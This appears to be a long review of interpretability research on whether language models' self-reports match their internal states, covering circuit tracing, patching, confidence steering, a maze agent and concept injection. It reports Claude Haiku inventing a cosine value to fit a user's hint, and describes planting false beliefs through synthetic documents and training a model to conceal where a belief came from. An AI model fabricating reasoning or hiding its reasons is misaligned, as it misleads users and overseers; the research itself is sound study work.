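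That is how schools teach addition, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from texts that teach this method but learned to add by a separate process. If so, Haiku can misreport its method without any motive to deceive, because the process that produces the explanation has no access to the one that does the addition. The evidence for the two paths is stronger than the evidence that Haiku never carries, since a graph can miss part of a computation. The researchers did show that the memorized rule affects Haiku's output. The features for that rule also help Haiku predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count up from 1959. When the researchers replaced the rule for 6 and 9 with the rule for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

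In the other case, the user asks Haiku to solve a problem it cannot solve, multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentions getting 4 by hand. Haiku writes that the cosine is 0.8, which gives 4. In the graph, 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so Haiku divides 4 by 5 and presents the result as the cosine.

Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made Haiku less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. When they gave Haiku a version with the square root of 0.64, which it can compute, it found the correct root whatever the user suggested. Hint tests can show that a hint changed an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. This experiment also shows how a particular false step came about.

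This leaves open why Haiku relied on the hint at all. The graphs don't explain the attention patterns, which determine what information each token receives from earlier ones. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of attention to the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a library that outsiders can use to make graphs for popular open-weight models.

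The researchers selected both cases from their successes. They were satisfied with the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and in the cosine problem they already suspected what they would find. An auditor with no prior suspicion would have a harder task.

### Patches that open an unused route

A predicted answer can still mislead a tester who replaces only part of an activation. Testers often do this because they expect a concept to occupy a single direction. To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, they move the activation *h* just far enough to match the other run's activation *h*′ in that direction:

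*h* + (*v·h*′ − *v·h*)*v*

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how replacing internal states can go wrong. The network turns an input *x* into three internal numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes its output as twice the second number plus the third, so the output is always *x*. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third passes the input on to the output.

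An input of 1 gives the internal numbers (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). These activations differ by 4/√2 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so patching the second into the first along that direction adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction carried the input. But the patch got this result by using a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second number, which is normally 0.

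The same thing happened in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 adds "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much GPT-2's preference for the right name fell, with 100 percent meaning that it vanished on average. They patched the small neural network in one layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little.

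| What they replaced | Fall in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole internal activation of that network | −8% |
| One direction, trained to change the answer | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| The part that cannot | 0% |

Replacing the whole internal state slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing one direction nearly halved the preference for it. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed a part of the direction that cannot affect the output on its own. This is what one would expect if the patch works like the one in the tiny network. A trained direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, which is one reason they consider patches there less prone to the problem.

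*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how patching one direction in an activation can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. For small changes, the effects of patching orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching everything. If patching one direction lowers GPT-2's preference by 46.7 percent and patching the whole activation raises it by 8 percent, the rest of the activation must raise it by roughly 55 percent. Training a direction to change the answer as much as possible favors directions that leave out this opposing effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess effect disappeared.

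Makelov and colleagues recommend always patching the whole state at the same place for comparison, because that involves no training. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patches already replace whole activations, so this problem does not affect their results. But the comparison does not expose every misleading direction. In the tiny network, replacing all three numbers changes the output from 1 to 5, the same change that patching the misleading direction produces. A tester would have to split the direction into its parts, as Makelov and colleagues did, to discover that one part is normally silent.

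Researchers disagree about whether such a route is an illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite some who would treat a well-supported case as evidence of real structure in the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their tiny network the distinction between the misleading direction and the genuine one depends on the choice of axes, and that after a rotation the misleading direction can take the role of the genuine one. They think this argument is much weaker for real models, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

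## Steering a belief and measuring report and action together

To patch a state, a tester needs a second prompt that produces the replacement. Steering instead adds a vector to the model's activations, at a strength the tester chooses. The tester can add the same vector to any prompt, and so can apply it both when the model acts and when it reports on itself, as the basic test requires.

### Making and applying the vector

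To make a steering vector for confidence, a tester collects some prompts on which the model is confident and others on which it is not. The tester records the activation at the same layer and token position for each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = mean activation when confident − mean activation when unconfident

In later runs, the tester adds the vector to the activation *h* at that layer:

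*h* → *h* + α*v*

A positive strength α should make the model more confident, and a negative one less confident. Suppose activations had only three numbers, with averages of (5, 2, 1) for the confident prompts and (3, 2, 2) for the others. The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (2, 0, −1). With α = 0.5, we add half of this vector to the activation (4, 7, 3) and get (5, 7, 2.5).

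The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common, such as the layout of the questions, but keeps every difference between them, including ones the tester did not intend. If most of the confident prompts were about geography, the vector would also push the model toward geography.

### Confidence and abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) uses steering to test whether a model's confidence determines if it answers a question or abstains. The four-phase study covers GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, none of which wrote out reasoning before answering.

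In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and could not abstain. The researchers corrected the probability of the chosen option for overconfidence and used the result as the model's confidence. For GPT-4o, they divided the scores behind the probabilities by 4.1, a constant that made confidence match accuracy on 1,000 other questions. If there are two options and their scores differ by 4.1, this lowers the leading option's probability from 98 to 73 percent.

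In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 percent, up from 63.7 percent when it had to answer every question.

The researchers then fitted a logistic model of the probability *p* that a model abstains:

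log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β_C *C* + β_D *D*

Here *C* is the confidence from the first phase, when abstaining was not an option, and *D* is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at a confidence of −(β₀ + β_D *D*)/β_C. For GPT-4o, this implicit threshold was about 77 percent. The change around it was gradual, roughly

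*p* = σ((0.77 − *C*) / 0.2).

GPT-4o would thus abstain about 73 percent of the time at 57 percent confidence and 27 percent of the time at 97 percent confidence. The threshold is approximate, because the coefficients that Kumaran and colleagues list for a version with confidence alone imply 56 percent.

Confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as the question's difficulty, its wording or how closely Wikipedia articles matched it, but it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. The correlation also doesn't show that confidence causes abstention, since some other feature of a question could affect both.

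### Steering Gemma's confidence

The third phase tested this by steering only Gemma, because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to GPT-4o's activations. The steering vector came from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained. In 25 of them, its best option was far more probable than abstaining, and in the other 25 the two were close in probability. The researchers scaled the vector to 3 percent of the typical length of an activation at each layer, multiplied it by factors from -2 to 2, and tested it on 500 new questions.

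Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered differed much less, at 59.2 percent with low-confidence steering and 53.7 percent with high-confidence steering. Gemma therefore gave wrong answers to about 43 percent of all questions when steered toward high confidence, compared with 14 percent when steered toward low confidence.

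Steering could have this effect by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing how Gemma acts on a given level of confidence. The researchers compared these routes using mediation analysis, which multiplies steering's effect on an intermediate quantity by that quantity's effect on abstention for each route.

The confidence route was measured by the shift in probability from abstaining to the best real option. Each unit of steering increased this shift by 0.11, and each unit of the shift lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product, calculated from unrounded values, is −0.55, or 67.1 percent of the total effect of −0.82. For the other route, the researchers fitted curves relating confidence to abstention with and without steering, and measured the gap between them at the same confidence. This change in the decision rule accounted for 26.2 percent of the total effect. A further −0.32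 went through neither route. The three parts add up to more than the total because effects on log-odds do not sum exactly, so the percentages are only a rough comparison.

The 67.1 percent is also weaker evidence than it appears. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real option. The quantity that supposedly explains abstention is the change in the margin between abstaining and the most probable real option. A vector that only made Gemma less likely to write "5", the number of the abstain option, would therefore also seem to work mostly through confidence. The steering vector could partly do this, because the researchers chose its 50 questions by the same margin.

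A vector made from first-phase activations would avoid this problem, since "5" was not an option then. Kumaran and colleagues used second-phase activations so that the vector would come from the setting in which they applied it. The case that confidence drives abstention therefore depends on two results together. Confidence measured before the model could abstain predicts abstention, and applying a vector related to confidence changes abstention.

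In the fourth phase, the models were instructed to answer only if they were more than *T* percent confident, with *T* between 0 and 100. All four models abstained more as *T* rose, but most did not apply the rule as stated. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when *T* was about 1.80*C* − 97.6, where *C* is its confidence in percent. At 80 percent confidence, that threshold is about 46, whereas a model that followed the rule exactly would switch from answering to abstaining at 80.

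| Model | Abstains without a stated threshold | Implicit threshold | Points of *T* that offset one point of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74.2% | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38.4% | 0.66 |

The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100 percent. Gemma's figure in the last column therefore reflects a favorable prompt.

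### What stated confidence adds

Kumaran and colleagues also had each model report its confidence. In a separate run after the first phase, they showed the model the question and its own answer and had it choose one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

These statements were poor predictors of whether an answer was correct, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the confidence computed from probabilities. But they improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even when those predictions already used the computed confidence and the features of the question. For GPT-4o, the two measures were about equally useful, and using both was better than using either alone.

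A model's stated confidence can thus match its behavior without being accurate. Whether it is also faithful depends on a causal link, but the study did not measure stated confidence under steering. If the vector that cut abstention to 7.0 percent also moved Gemma's statements toward "Almost certain", that would be evidence of a link. If the statements stayed the same, the vector would affect only the action.

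To find out where the two measures come from, the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer. The probes explained 39 percent of the variation in stated confidence and 58 percent in computed confidence. Each measure reflected information in the activations that the other lacked, but neither added anything once the activations were known. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe both as partial readouts of a richer internal state. The activations still predicted abstention well when the researchers accounted for both measures, though nobody knows what the extra information is.

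This result is more informative for stated confidence, which the model gives in another run, than for computed confidence, because the network calculates those probabilities from the same activations. Even so, a vector of thousands of numbers will usually contain more information than any single number derived from it.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examined both action and report in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B prompts that set two answers against each other. In one example, they cited the BBC for the claim that New York is France's capital, then asked which city the capital is. They measured how often they could decode "Paris" or "New York" from a model's activations while it reasoned. Amplifying one candidate made it the model's final answer in 66.7 to 85.4 percent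 of cases. After seeing examples, the models could also often estimate how dominant a candidate was in their own activations. But the amplified state may not be a belief, because strengthening "New York" may make the model more likely to write those words without changing what it represents as the capital of France.

### Controls

In the basic test, steering with random vectors shows how much of a change comes from disturbance alone. Kumaran and colleagues instead compared steered runs with unsteered ones, but Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used random vectors in a similar experiment in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

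They asked three models 4,000 factual questions, six times each, and let them say "I don't know". They made a steering vector for "unknown" from the difference between questions a model never got right and those it got right at least once. They looked at questions the model never got right and had first answered wrongly rather than with "I don't know". They called the error uncertain if the same wrong answer came up in at most two of the five other attempts, and confident if it came up in at least four. The table gives the increase in abstentions in percentage points.

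| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the effect therefore depends on the direction. But random pushes also moved uncertain errors more than confident ones, and the difference grew with stronger pushes. An answer is easier to change when the model gave it only slightly more probability than the alternatives. Without the random vectors for comparison, a tester might take the larger effect on uncertain errors as proof that the model was using its own uncertainty.

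Steering toward "unknown" rarely helped the models find the right answer, even when they had produced it in another attempt. The models abstained on most of the questions they never got right, so the "unknown" vector, like the confidence vector, may mainly represent abstaining.

Another control is to match the vectors' strength. Two vectors of the same length can disturb a network by very different amounts, and the right length varies between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a length of about 10 in Llama and 40,000 in Gemma. They therefore compared vectors only at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions after 200 neutral sentences by the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Vectors matched on neutral text may still disrupt the task by different amounts, but this comparison is fairer than one at equal length.

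Testers also have to check that the steered model still functions, because steering can break a model without changing its beliefs, for example by making it answer everything with the same word. In a multiple-choice task, they can measure accuracy. Gemma would have been right about 25 percent of the time by guessing, so its accuracy of more than 50 percent under the strongest steering shows that it was still using its knowledge. When a model writes longer text, testers have to check that the text remains fluent and on topic.

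### Probe directions and steering directions

Testers often steer a model along the direction that a probe has found, which is a natural way to test what Herrmann and Levinstein call "use", one of their four criteria for belief. Mendozza and Søgaard found that this steering reliably changed behavior. Their results for belief-like states were especially encouraging in single attention heads, the units that carry out a layer's attention step.

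Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, got the opposite result. They trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would solve a math problem. The training set had 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems with the same mix of topics and similar lengths. The probes were right 70 to 75 percent of the time. When the researchers steered three models along the probe's direction, the final solutions did not change. They concluded that steering a belief one can decode does not necessarily change what a model does.

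This experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. Becoming more confident about a problem does not teach a student how to solve it. Confidence might affect whether a model attempts the problem or checks its work, as it seemed to affect abstention in Gemma. The probe's labels also recorded whether the model succeeded, not whether it expected to, so the probe may have been measuring the problem's difficulty.

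The direction may also be the cause. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects a concept usually differs from the one that best changes it.

An invented example with two numbers per activation shows why. On average, true statements score 2 higher than false ones on the first number and 1 higher on the second, so the difference in means is (2, 1). Among statements with the same truth value, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.25. If the two vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by that number's variance, which gives (0.5, 4). The probe gives most weight to the second number because it is less noisy, so a push along the probe's direction hardly changes the first number, which accounts for most of the difference between true and false statements. This push moves the activation only 55 percent as far toward the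 true statements as an equally long push along the difference in means.

The two directions are the ends of a continuous family,

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances among statements with the same truth value, and *I* is the identity matrix. At λ = 0, this gives the best probe in the example, and as λ grows, *w* approaches the difference in means.

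Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of λ and the difference in means, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in means had only 0.60 to 0.89. The directions that steered best were much closer to the difference in means than the best probes were. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference in means did when both had the same side effect. The same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly. When the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering, this gain disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third.

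Mallen and colleagues had seen a similar split in their "Alice" and "Bob" models. So if steering along a probe's direction has no effect, a tester should try steering along the difference in means before concluding that the model doesn't use the belief. The evidence comes from three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Sadeghi and Becker also measured shifts in preference, which may be too small to change the model's answer.

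### Beliefs and moves in the maze

Okcu and colleagues studied a more complicated case than a single choice to abstain based on confidence. In their maze, the one in which the model walked into walls, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote its reasoning and chose one of four directions. The researchers analyzed 3,194 of these decisions.

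The model can make a bad move because it has a false belief about the maze, values the wrong outcome, or fails to act on either. To tell these apart, the researchers estimated the model's beliefs with probes for its position, the key and the door. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer what it values, by looking for the values that would make the observed moves most probable.

They then calculated the regret of each move. This is how much worse it is, on average, than the best move in each position where the model might be. Regret has two parts. The belief-action gap is the value lost because the model did not choose the best single move given its beliefs. The value of information is what it could gain by learning its true position before moving. If *Q*(*a*) is the value of move *a* and E is the average over positions, weighted by the model's beliefs, then

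gap = max E[*Q*(*a*)] − E[*Q*(chosen move)]

value of information = E[max *Q*(*a*)] − max E[*Q*(*a*)].

In this invented example, the probes suggest that the model assigns a 60 percent probability to being at position A and 40 percent to being at B.

| Move | Value at A | Value at B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| RIGHT | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| LEFT | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

The model moves LEFT, which has an expected value of 1.4 given its beliefs. The best choice given those beliefs was UP, with an expected value of 3.4, so the gap is 3.4 − 1.4 = 2.0. If the model knew its position, it could choose UP at A and RIGHT at B, for an expected value of 4.6. The value of information is therefore 4.6 − 3.4 = 1.2. The total regret is 3.2, of which better perception would remove only 1.2.

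The researchers compared the moves that the model made after reasoning with moves that it made when they forced it to choose at once.

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fit its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. The position probe found the exact cell 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after. Reasoning therefore seems to help the model act on its beliefs about the maze more than it makes those beliefs more precise.

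The estimates behind these figures are rough. On new positions, the inferred values predicted 29.2 percent of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2 percent of those made after reasoning. Guessing at random among the four directions would predict 25 percent. If the values describe the model's preferences badly, its moves will look inconsistent with them, so part of the fall in the gap may only reflect a better fit. The position probe also read only the last few tokens before the move, and after a long chain of thought the model may represent its position at other tokens.

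### When the move is settled

The researchers also forced the model to choose a move at many points in its reasoning. The probability that it chose its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter. The median commitment point came 49 percent of the way through the text, after the model had changed its preference an average of six times. When the model explicitly settled on a move in the text, it did so a median of 523 tokens after the commitment point.

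In 46 decisions, the researchers asked the model along the way whether each neighboring cell was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The accuracy of these six reports barely changed around the commitment point, from 82.8 to 83.0 percent. Only 14 of 682 changes in the model's preferred move coincided with a report becoming right or wrong. When the model switched from a best move to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct in 66 of 161 cases.

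The model's moves can therefore get worse while it still describes its surroundings correctly. None of the six questions is about the route, so this doesn't show that the reports are unfaithful. A model that forgets it has to fetch the key first could answer all six correctly and still turn the wrong way.

### Why text redirected the moves and activation edits did not

To find out what controls the model's move, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model gave the move that the reasoning had led to a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the move originally chosen for the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence saying that the second-favorite move was correct always changed the model's choice when the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and changed it in 62.5 percent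 of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 percent of cases.

The researchers then edited activations over the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could measure how decided the model was. Steering toward a particular move succeeded in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as with a random vector of the same length. Replacing a few directions with those from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the entire activations over those tokens produced it in 20.8 percent of cases at the best layer.

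This contrast is weaker evidence about text and activations than it seems. The added sentence names a move, which the model can copy. A transplant may replace hundreds of tokens at every layer, while the activation edits left all the earlier reasoning in place for the model to read again. The probe also tracked how settled the model's choice was, not which move it had chosen. The researchers had no vector known to steer this model, so they could not check whether their method would have detected one that worked. They conclude only that these particular edits failed to control the move, not that the model ignores the information.

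The same difference in reach may explain why steering worked much better on Gemma. Gemma answered with a single token right after the prompt, so the researchers could change its state at the point where it decided. In the maze, the model had typically written about 1,500 tokens by the time it moved and had chosen its move halfway through. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether their method would work when a model's uncertainty is spread over a long chain of thought.

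## Planting a known belief or motive and asking about it

In the maze, researchers had to estimate what the model believed before they could compare its beliefs with its moves. Bai observes in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (2026) that the only ground truth for a model's account of itself is often the behavior the account is supposed to explain. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a belief, preference or secret in the model, so that they know the correct answer in advance and can check the model's report against it. Researchers call a model trained to have a known belief, motive or flaw a model organism, after the flies and mice of biology. Examples include the "Alice" and "Bob" models of Mallen and colleagues. Experimenters know only what they tried to plant, so they first have to check that the model acquired it.

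### False facts from synthetic documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F, when it is actually about 350°F. They described a world in which the false claim is true, and a language model wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. The researchers put a tag at the start of each document, mixed the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained Llama to predict the text, much as in the first stage of a model's training. Without the tags and web pages, the model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

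They planted 24 false facts, one at a time. Some concerned events after Llama's training data ended, so the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. Others, such as a law of gravity that depends on the cube of the distance instead of the square, conflicted with basic science. For comparison, the researchers stated the same facts in a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. They also tried AlphaEdit, a method that rewrites individual associations in the weights.

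To test whether the facts changed the model's behavior, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on a fact but didn't mention it. For the cake fact, the tasks included writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Both the documents and the prompt usually led the model to act on the false facts, though less so for the most blatant ones, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. A model can treat whatever its prompt states as an instruction, so the prompt's success suggests that acting on a claim is weak evidence of believing it.

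The two methods differed more when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the planted claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually defended it, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Letting a trained Qwen model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still answered 450°F.

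The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. If a tester saw only one of these results, their conclusion about whether the model believed the law would depend on which one they saw.

Standard truth probes did not distinguish prompted models from trained ones. For all but the most blatantly false statements, the probes usually classified the planted statement as true and the correct one as false in both kinds of model. But the prompted models often abandoned the same planted statements when challenged, which supports Friedman and Duede's worry that a probe's result can reflect acceptance rather than belief.

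A stricter probe did find differences. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects they had not planted. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a planted falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of this difference.

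### One model for many facts

Training a new model for every fact is expensive. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever appears in a marked field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document, and then tested it on new false facts. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned, even in its chain of thought, that the prompt had supplied it.

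On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. When users pushed back, the model also gave up its beliefs more readily than models trained on one fact each.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source, which raised the rate further. As they acknowledge, training against their own measure makes it harder to trust. The original model often went along with the fact and said that it came from the prompt, which accurately reported its reason. A model that has learned to leave this out will look more convinced, although it may only have become less faithful in reporting its reasons.

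The researchers therefore also translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted how often terms such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact but rare in the retrained models. This is better evidence than the models' answers, because the reward depended only on written text. However, the researchers had fitted the translation method to the original model, so training may have moved the signal to where the method could no longer detect it.

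### Randomly chosen preferences

A model can often describe its preferences correctly by guessing what most people prefer. To rule this out, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues gave models random preferences in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). Atkinson and colleagues later used the same design, with 100 fictitious characters who each weigh five attributes.

Each character makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in size, ceiling height and three other attributes. Each attribute *i* has a random weight *w*ᵢ between −100 and 100. If *x*ᵢ is an option's value on that attribute, scaled so that attributes are comparable, Macbeth picks the option with the higher total

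score = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights behind them by logistic regression, as Freedman and Toni did. They asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute in separate conversations, so the models could not infer the answer from their earlier choices.

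| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights planted and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Unplanted preferences, before practice at reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Unplanted preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

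The first row shows that the planting worked, and the second shows that common sense was almost no help in guessing the weights. The trained models could therefore report something they had learned only from examples. Their reports were still rough, since a correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights the models used.

Plunkett and colleagues gave the models practice at reporting by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The resulting correlations are close to the highest the researchers know of for people, about 0.80.

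Practice also improved reports about characters the models had never trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. This is encouraging, because most of what a tester wants to know about a model was not planted. But common sense can again help the models report accurately, since their choices for Jean Valjean reflect ordinary assumptions about what people like. These reports would therefore need to be compared with an outsider's guesses, as in Nisbett and Wilson.

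The researchers do not claim that the models introspected, even for the random weights. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's weights, which is the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett warn about. Atkinson and colleagues found that choosing and reporting peaked at the same layer in models that reported well, which makes a shared source more plausible but doesn't prove it.

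### Injecting a concept

Fine-tuning changes so many weights that nobody knows exactly what state it leaves the model in. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted a known state directly by steering. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words, such as "dust", then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

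Lindsey counted a run as a success only if the model reported a thought before writing the word for the injected concept, and then named the right concept. Just asking a steered model what it is thinking about would be a poor test, because the vector for dust makes the word "dust" more likely in any answer. To notice an injection, the model must register something about its own state, at least that it is unusual.

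At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 runs without an injection. In some failed runs, the vector still visibly affected its text. With the vector for "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Researchers have since repeated the test on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two large ones. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports that the study used 821 concepts, and is also the source for the two models' detection rates. The figures for Gemma come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up that Lindsey co-wrote. All of the rates count any claim to detect a thought, whether or not the model named the right concept.

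| Model | Detects an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Before its chat training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not one had been planted. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations that makes it decline requests, raised Gemma's detection rate far more than its false-alarm rate, possibly because chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts.

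### Does steering just make the model say yes?

A vector might also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, recorded the scores that Llama 3.1 8B gave to YES and NO before converting them into probabilities, a more sensitive measure than counting answers. The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised YES relative to NO by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were nearly identical in all 40 combinations of layer and strength. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same null result from 40 combinations, with figures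 similar enough that the two papers may share data.

Counting answers can hide such a shift. Suppose a model's score for YES starts 1 point below NO on the question about thoughts and 10 points below on "Is the Earth flat?", and an injection adds 2 points to both. The probability of YES rises from 27 to 73 percent on the first question, but only from 0.005 to 0.03 percent on the second. The model then appears to notice the thought while answering the factual question as before.

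*Introspection or entropy?* raises this objection and compares scores in 14 open models. On average, injections moved answers to the question about thoughts no further toward yes than answers to factual questions. But the difference ranged from +4.14 in one small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one, so the average describes few of the models well. The post argues that injections make models less sure of any firm answer. As this explanation predicts, injections pushed several models away from yes on questions such as "Is the Earth round?"

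Hahami and colleagues also injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. Llama found the right sentence up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, though only when the injection came in the first few layers. A general shift toward yes or toward uncertainty cannot explain this result, because it would not help Llama choose the right sentence.

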